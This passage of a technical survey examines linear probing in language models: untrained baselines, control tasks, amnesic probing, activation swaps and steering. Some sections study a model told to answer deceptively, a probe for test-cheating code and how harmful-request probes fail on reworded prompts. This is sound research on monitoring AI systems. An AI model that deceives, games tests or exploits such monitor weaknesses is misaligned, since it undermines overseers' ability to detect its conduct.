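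It also matters which weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT, an older language model, with 100 copies that keep its trained word embeddings but have random weights in every layer above them. The comparison measures how far the pretrained model exceeds these copies, and using 100 copies rather than one shows how much the baseline varies by chance. On a spatial task, passing the embeddings through random layers made the information harder to read, with $R^2$ falling to about 0.38 at the last layer. A pretrained model could beat that baseline just by preserving what was already in the embeddings, so its last layer should also be compared with the embeddings.

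Random copies of current language models do have less readable structure than the trained versions, at least when researchers look for it in a few activation dimensions at a time. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for 175 features on both:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Features scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
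| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 |

The scores are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5, so the random networks did much better than guessing. The paper attributes this to the random layers preserving similarities between the input embeddings. A full linear probe can combine thousands of dimensions, so it might recover much more from a random network than this search did.

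### Control tasks and description length

Before these tests, researchers worried mainly that the probe itself was learning the task. Hewitt and Liang's answer was the control task. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as a verb, and fitted a second probe to predict these invented labels. Nothing in language connects a word to its random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising the label. They then calculated

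$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

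Selectivity also differed between the two networks whose accuracies were almost equal. It was 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does as well there must be using something else the model learned. This argument is plausible but indirect, because accuracy on the real task differed by only 0.3 points. Nearly all of the difference in selectivity came from the control task, where accuracy was about 65% on the second layer and 76% on the untrained network.

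Later work questioned what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word the same label everywhere, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was lower when the probe read a random model instead of a trained one, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe. This is a problem for comparing models, because training that only made words harder to identify would lower control accuracy and so raise selectivity, without making parts of speech any easier to read.

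A control still works if it matches the shortcut that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run without that reasoning, and fitted probes to predict which activations would let the model answer correctly. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore fitted control probes to labels shuffled among activations at the same position. At the layers it focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

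Description-length probing measures how much effort the probe needs to reach a given accuracy, rather than subtracting a second accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine one person sending the labels to another who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe, but 152 bits with a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9.

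The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has no prediction to help it. Both people then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived:

$$L = t_1\log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations})$$

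where $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $C$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks and $p_i$ is the probe fitted on the first $i$ blocks. A property that the probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. One that it has to memorise gives a long code, even if the final accuracy is high.

On ELMo's word vectors, a neural probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. But the description length was longer for the control task, at 302,000 bits against 173,000 for parts of speech. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the control task, but all ten gave a shorter description length for parts of speech.

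Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. These are the results for parts of speech, with a different dataset and probe:

| Activations | Accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 91.3% | 462,000 bits |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294,000 bits |
| First layer, trained | 97.8% | 192,000 bits |

The trained and random first layers differ by 2.1 points in accuracy, but the random layer's code is about 50% longer. The random layer still saves 168,000 bits over word vectors alone, apparently because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. The trained layer saves 270,000 bits, so training accounts for the other 102,000. Voita and Titov prefer compression ratios, and by that measure the random layer's gain is less than half of the trained layer's. Description length makes the effect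 of training easier to see, but a comparison with the untrained copy is still necessary to tell how much of a short code is due to training.

### Dating the appearance of a feature

An untrained baseline can also show when a feature appears during training. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and graph search. The models' loss often stayed almost flat over a large range of training compute and then fell suddenly. The researchers asked whether the models were learning anything during the flat stretch.

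One study fitted linear probes for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry bits in addition. At each compute budget, it fitted the probes on 10,000 examples and measured their loss on 1,000 new ones, for both the trained model and a copy with random weights. A carry bit depends on the input digits, so a probe on the random copy may predict it better than chance. A feature counts as learned only once the trained model's probe has a lower loss than the random copy's.

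By this standard, the carry bits at early positions appeared before the loss fell, for both addition and multiplication. Naidu and colleagues call features that appear before the drop in loss quiet features, and they call those that appear with it or after it loud features. Removing the carry bits from a trained 16-bit addition model raised its loss from below $10^{-9}$ to 0.03, so they weren't just a by-product. Most of the curves compare separate models trained with different amounts of compute, but quiet features also appeared within single training runs.

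Many quiet features became harder to decode again after the loss had fallen. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs may have led to a different representation, but did not test this. Anyone who compared only the final model with its untrained copy could have missed that training had produced these features.

### Classifiers that see only the text

An untrained network still has the model's architecture and perhaps its embeddings. A simpler reference uses only word counts. When these predict the labels as well as a probe does, as in Laubrock's study of human and AI writing, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

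*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on probes for harmful requests. They combined datasets of harmful and ordinary prompts and trained probes on the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe was already 97.9% accurate after the first layer, so later layers could raise accuracy only slightly.

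With both methods so close to 100%, the comparison cannot show whether they rely on the same cues. To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama that had classified 99.5% of the original prompts correctly now classified only 20.6% correctly, which means that it flagged about four fifths of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned the style of the harmful dataset. (Some of the replacements are odd English, which may also have contributed.)

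The probes also did badly on new datasets. One that was 99.5% accurate on its own data detected only 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. A misplaced threshold may explain part of this, since the detection rate does not show how the probe ranked these prompts against ordinary requests. Still, when Wang and colleagues asked the three models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They could recognise harmful requests, but the probes' training data had provided an easier way to separate the classes.

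Probe accuracy differed little between the base and chat versions of each model. On AdvBench, accuracy for the base and chat versions was 46.7% and 41.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, 45.7% and 43.4% with Qwen2.5-14B, and 33.1% and 34.2% with Gemma-3-4B. The chat version did better only for Gemma, although Wang and colleagues describe the chat versions as slightly better overall. If both probes mainly detect a prompt's style, we can learn little from these differences about how chat training changed the representation of harmfulness.

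Better data can make the shortcut less useful. Tsatsos's probes, for example, had a clearer advantage over a text-only classifier on XSTest's similarly worded prompts than on OR-Bench. Researchers can also make beating a text-only classifier part of the test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks moral distinctions through pretraining, fits a word-frequency classifier at each checkpoint and requires one of its probes to beat that classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends two controls, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

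Even the strongest text-only baseline needs some limit on its power. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the input that the text lacks. A sufficiently powerful text-only classifier, such as another large language model, could therefore match any probe for a property of the text. If a probe beats a word-count baseline, the property is easier to read from the activations than from word counts. An untrained network's activations might also beat that baseline, so the result does not show that training was responsible.

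When two models process the same texts, the text-only score is the same for both, so it cannot explain why a probe does better on one of them. But the probe may do better because that model's activations make the words that predict the label easier to detect, not because the feature itself changed. Testing both probes on texts where those words no longer predict the label helps distinguish these explanations.

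## Do models use the directions that probes find?

A probe can beat both an untrained network and a word-count classifier and still find a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Someone who reports that a probe has found a model's toxicity feature may be making up to three claims:

- The property is decodable from the activations.
- The probe direction matches one feature inside the model.
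- The model's later computation depends on that direction.

### How each claim can fail

A model can use information that a linear probe cannot decode, as Saurez and colleagues' transformer for division did.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which the second claim fails. Suppose a model represents whether a shape is red and whether it is a triangle along two separate directions, so that the activation is $(r, t)$, with each number 0 or 1. A probe can compute $r + t - 1.5$, which is positive only for red triangles. The probe is perfectly accurate, but its direction is 45 degrees from both features. It combines the two features to detect red triangles, and the model has no feature for red triangles.

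Probes could also combine separate features in real language models. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender, whether the person is alive, and particular sports. A probe for living female footballers could add up these neurons' activations and appear to have found a dedicated feature.

The second claim can be false even if the third is true. For example, if the later layers respond only to redness, moving an activation along the "red triangle" direction will still change the output, because that direction has a component along the "red" direction.

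The third claim fails in a tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network takes a number $x$ and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

A probe can read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ never changes the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers test the third claim by running the model up to some layer, editing the activation there, running the remaining layers as usual and comparing the output with that of an unedited run. For example, the activation $h = (2, 1)$ has a projection of $\hat w \cdot h = 2$ onto the probe direction $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$.

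Removing a probe's direction from an activation means subtracting the activation's projection onto it. For the activation $(2,1)$ and the unit direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, this gives $(2,1) - 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. If the model then does worse at its task, it probably used information along that direction. However, removal sets the projection to zero, which may be far from normal. If harmless texts project to about 4 and toxic ones to about 6, removal puts every text well outside the usual range. Setting the projection to the average, 5, avoids this.

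Adding $3\hat w$ instead gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, with a projection of 5. This edit tests whether the later layers respond to the direction at all. The researcher chooses the multiple, and a large enough multiple can produce activations that no text would produce.

Swapping uses a second input to decide how far to move:

1. Run the model on input A, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the projection $p_A$.
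2. Run it on input B, such as "The Colosseum is in", up to the same layer and position, and compute $p_B$.
3. Replace B's activation with $h_B + (p_A - p_B)\hat w$.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether its answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If $h_B = (2, 1)$ and $p_A = 5$, the swap again gives $(3.8, 3.4)$. A swap is an addition whose size comes from a real input, so the projection stays within its normal range. The full edited activation may still be one that no input produces.

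### Amnesic probing

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model used some of this information. They studied six grammatical and naming properties of words in BERT, a model that predicts words in a text.

One probe direction is rarely the only one from which a property can be decoded. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a probe, projected out its directions, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it originally did about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

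| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
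| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations far better than guessing, but removing the directions they used did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing the directions for broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for random directions. The errors also involved part of speech. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, its predictions changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say", replacing a conjunction and a preposition with verbs.

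Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction. They tested only six properties, too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that probe accuracy need not track importance. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because it required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as damaging.

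A property may also matter in only some layers. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, but removing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy most. For broad parts of speech, removal lowered accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network. A researcher who picks the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore miss a layer where the model relies on the property.

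### Removing too much or too little

A drop in performance after removing a probe's direction is evidence that the model uses the probed property only if the removal took out that property and not a correlated feature. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data after enough training.

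Suppose the first number in an activation represents profession and the second gender. Examples of one gender have the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and examples of the other have $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The second number alone separates the genders, and the nearest examples are a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a probe in the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ puts all four examples a distance of 1.41 from its boundary, so fitting the probe gives this direction instead.

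Projecting out that direction turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, 3)$ into $(-2, 2)$. The first example no longer encodes profession, but the second still contains information about gender. A second round would also remove $(-0.71, 0.71)$, leaving both examples at $(0, 0)$.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, removing the unwanted property destroyed more information about the main task as the two became more strongly correlated, until the classifier was guessing. Amnesic probing could therefore lead researchers to conclude that a model uses a property when it uses a correlated one. This weakens the evidence for parts of speech more than the result for phrase boundaries, because removing phrase boundaries did no damage, so there is none to attribute to the loss of other features.

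Elazar and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to between 93% and 97% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The labels made up for most of the damage, although the retraining itself added 3 or 4 points.

The phrase-boundary result has the opposite weakness, because the property may still have been present in a form the linear probes could not detect. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The correct verb depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural, not on "keys".

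The edited activation was then checked with validation probes fitted on separate data. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities for the edited property are to the intended ones. For an edit meant to remove a yes-or-no property, the target probability is 0.5. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, it is 0.3 from the target, and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. Selectivity measures how little the probabilities for the other noun change.

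At the last layer, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. Canby and colleagues then used the same probes to push each activation across the boundary, from singular to plural or the reverse. Completeness rose to 1.00, while selectivity fell to 0.72. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before this edit and almost never after it.

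The probe directions were therefore effective, even though removing them had worked badly. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has an impossible goal, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes had never been fitted on activations with the subject's number removed, so the probes' own errors may explain part of the low completeness score.

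Canby and colleagues also reply to Kumar and colleagues that earlier critics tested only linear removal and asked whether a model could be retrained to use what remained. Interpretability researchers want to know what the existing model already uses. The distinction is fair, but the better edit had a selectivity of 0.72, so it also changed what the probes could detect about the other noun.

Pushing activations along linear probe directions was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. In earlier layers, edits based on nonlinear probes did better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The paper's editing method reached perfect completeness on these models and was usually the most reliable of the four compared.

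### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Swapping avoids impossible values along the direction, but it can mislead in another way. In the tiny network with $h = (x, 0, x)$, the first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Makelov and colleagues swapped values along $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, a direction that combines the two.

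Suppose the network is processing $x = 1$ and we replace its value along the direction with the value from $x = 5$. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if the network used the direction to carry the input. Swapping only the first number or only the second leaves the output at 1. The variation in the first number determines the size of the edit, and the edit changes the second number, which the network does not normally use, from 0 to 2.

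Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names to produce it. They swapped the value along a direction between sentences with opposite name orders, and searched for the direction where this changed the answer most. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that, on average, the model no longer preferred either name.

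| What they swapped | Inside the MLP at layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping the activation inside the MLP along a single direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation had almost none. At least three quarters of the dimensions of that activation have no effect on the MLP's output, and most of the direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

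The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Every earlier layer's contribution at a token position goes through the residual stream, so nothing at that position can bypass the edit. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there less prone to the illusion. A difference-of-means direction has some further protection, because an activation value with the same average in both classes contributes nothing to it. The misleading directions were instead found by searching for whatever changed the output most.

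Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as an ordinary fact about how networks distribute information, and they argue that the check for it can reject good directions. For example, the third number in the tiny network clearly carries the input, but when they kept only the part of that direction that the output weights act on, the swap from 1 to 5 gave an output of just 1.8.

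That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse. Rescaling also restores the full output for the misleading direction, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions.

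Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. This is a reasonable objection to the name experiment, though Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one part that halves the preference is still important. The objection does not apply to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where swaps along MLP directions often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction that affects later computation. Swapping the whole activation as well is an easy precaution.

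### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a probe direction affects the output, the features that contribute most to the direction may not be the ones that cause the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it judge factual statements "True" or "False". Their truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers, which showed that the direction affected the model's behaviour.

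They split it up with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of its 16,384 learned directions, or features:

$$h \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

Here $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which is how much weight the probe gives each feature, and then by the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in $f_i$ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

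Next they subtracted the contributions $f_id_i$ of three sets of features. Shared features ranked near the top of both lists, probe-only features ranked high only for the probe, and the rest were random. The three sets always had the same number of features. The table gives the share of answers that changed:

| Test | Features in each set | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 16 to 54 | 13.0% to 26.9% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
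| Average of five resamples | 23 | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 28 | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The held-out test is the fairest because Tiwari and colleagues chose the direction and the features on one half of the statements and measured the changes on the other. In that test, the gap between shared and probe-only features was 3.7 points. With about 800 statements, that is roughly two and a half standard errors, so the gap is probably real but much smaller than the one in the headline comparison (27% versus 6%).

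Some gap is also expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. However, the gradient ranking cannot explain the whole gap, since its top 16 features changed only 5.4% of answers.

Part of the problem is that ranking features by their probe weights ignores how active they are. A feature with a weight of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, using no information about the model's output. Subtracting these features changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore a good guide to the influential features once they accounted for activity.

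Tiwari and colleagues conclude that 16 shared features recover two thirds of the direction's effect, because subtracting them changed 12.1% of answers. But the subtraction changed the probe's score by only about 5%. Each feature's vector also has components outside the probe direction, and those may have caused most of the effect.

The edits also did not make the model more honest. In a test of 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

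The main results cover one model, one layer and one autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe for code that cheats its tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so they could not use the autoencoder to explain it. They left out a logistic truth probe because the features with the largest weights changed with the strength of the probe's penalty.

### What successful steering establishes

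Many probe directions affect behaviour. Steering along them has reduced toxicity, flipped judgements of truth and made chat models refuse harmless requests. In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the board position that their probes had found, and the model's moves changed, which confirmed that it used this representation. These results would be very surprising if probes mostly found directions with no role in the model.

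Suppose a later neuron takes the dot product of the activation with weights $g$. Adding $\alpha\hat w$ changes the neuron's input by

$$\alpha\,(g \cdot \hat w)$$

so any direction that is not at right angles to $g$ has some effect. If $g = (1, 0)$ and $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$, adding $5\hat w$ raises the input by 3, although the second number does nothing. Successful steering therefore establishes that the direction overlaps with something the later layers respond to. It does not establish that the direction is exactly the one they read, or that ordinary differences between texts along it are large enough to matter.

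The evidence that a model uses a direction is stronger if swapping the component along it between real inputs also has the expected effect, and if removing the direction hurts performance. Makelov and colleagues found a residual-stream direction with unusually good support of this kind. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant later attention heads were most sensitive, and the researchers traced which earlier heads wrote to it. However, they found it by optimising its effect on the output, and few probe directions have gone through the same checks.

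### Consequences for comparing two models

In the tiny network, a probe can mislead someone comparing a trained model with its reference. If training changed the activation from $(x, 0, x)$ to $(3x, 0, x)$, a probe on the first number would show that the feature had become three times as strong, but the output would still be $x$.

Suppose training changes the output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(0, 2, 0)$ but leaves the activations unchanged. The output is then zero for every input. A probe would have the same direction and accuracy as before, and the projection shift would be zero, even though the network no longer does its task.

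With output weights of $(1, 2, 0)$, even the network's behaviour stays the same. It still returns $x$, but using the first number instead of the third. Only an intervention would reveal the switch, because swapping the third number would no longer change the output.

Steering the smaller Olmo 3 model towards "test" became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, although the direction hardly rotated. A change in how later layers use the direction may also help explain this.

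## Can a probe be fitted so that it finds a direction the model uses?

Two equally accurate probes can have very different effects when researchers push a model's activations along their directions. The best-known evidence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which compared logistic probes for truth with differences of means.

### Equally accurate probes, unequal effects

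Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They tested the directions on a different kind of statement, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They had already swapped whole activations between prompts to find the layers and token positions where a statement's truth affected the answer. At those layers and positions, they added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the answers didn't change and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it had labelled true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it had labelled false ones.

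| Statements used for fitting | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
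| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the translation statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference-of-means direction had a much larger effect. In the larger model the gap in effect was small and sometimes reversed.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the average false statement to the average true statement's score on that probe. For the difference of means, this step is the whole of $\Delta\mu$. For a logistic direction $\hat w$ at an angle $\varphi$ to $\Delta\mu$, it is

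$$(\hat w \cdot \Delta\mu)\,\hat w$$

which has length $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\cos\varphi$ and a component along $\Delta\mu$ of only $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\cos^2\varphi$. If only that component affected the answers, an angle of about 65 degrees would explain the results for cities in the smaller model, and angles of that size are common.

Later studies controlled the steering strength in other ways and often found the same ranking. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, and used the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. The difference of means and the linear probe did not differ significantly as detectors, with average AUCs of 0.942 and 0.940. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined scores were 0.239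 for the difference of means and 0.098 for the probe.

Both scores are poor, since asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A direction that Wu and Arora's team trained jointly for detection and steering scored 0.543, with a detection AUC of 0.938, so one direction can detect and steer fairly well. How researchers select a direction also matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the features of sparse autoencoders, which raised the autoencoders' score from 0.165 to close to that of low-rank fine-tuning (0.615).

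*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared a linear probe with the difference of means in Llama-3.1-70B. The probe was better at separating headings for code from headings for reasoning, with an AUC of 1.000 compared with 0.945, but steering with it reduced tool use less. With all directions set to the same length, average tool use on maths problems was 0.235 when steering with the difference of means, 1.235 with the probe, and 1.755 with a probe fitted on shuffled labels.

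The difference of means doesn't always have the largest effect. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested nine Pythia models on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" after "author" and "are" after "authors". They swapped the component along each direction between matched sentences and measured the change in the log-odds of the two answers. The logistic probe had a larger effect than the difference of means in all nine models, with 3.42 against 2.91 in the largest. LDA scored 0.27 there, hardly better than a random direction. The logistic probe's larger effect can't be explained by it moving activations further, because a swap moves them less, on average, along a direction that is far from $\Delta\mu$.

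The two recipes may also give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases. It was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

Good separation between the classes is still a useful sign when the method of fitting the direction stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, across 36 behaviours, steering with a difference-of-means direction was more reliable when the classes were better separated along that direction. This finding helps a researcher choose which behaviour to steer, but not which fitting method to use.

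### Why a probe puts weight on directions that hardly vary

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives one reason an accurate probe can have almost no effect. It considers a ridge regression that predicts a continuous quantity $f$, such as a person's year of birth, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights.

The derivation describes each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, after subtracting the means from the activations and the target. These coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. If $z_j$ is example $j$'s coordinate along one component, the weight $w$ on that component minimises

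$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$w\,(z_1^2 + \dots + z_n^2 + \lambda) = z_1 f_1 + \dots + z_n f_n$$

Dividing both sides by $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, which gives

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. Even a component unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it in a finite sample. If the standard deviations of the component and the target are $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$, this accidental covariance is typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n$. Dividing by the variance, $\sigma_v^2$, gives a typical weight of

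$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt n}$$

which grows without limit as the component varies less.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component carries the feature, while another hardly varies and is related to the target only by chance.

| | Component with the feature | Component with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.4 | 0.00011 |
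| Weight without a penalty | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.076 | 0.00009 |

The penalty reduces the angle between the probe's direction and the component with the feature from 85 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree.

The noisy component dominates the probe's direction but has little effect on its predictions, so the problem is hard to see in the predictions. Multiplying each weight by its component's standard deviation shows that the noisy component changes the score by about 0.01 from one example to another, while the feature changes it by 0.2.

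As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the probe's weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the target, so even a component with high variance gets no weight if that covariance is zero.

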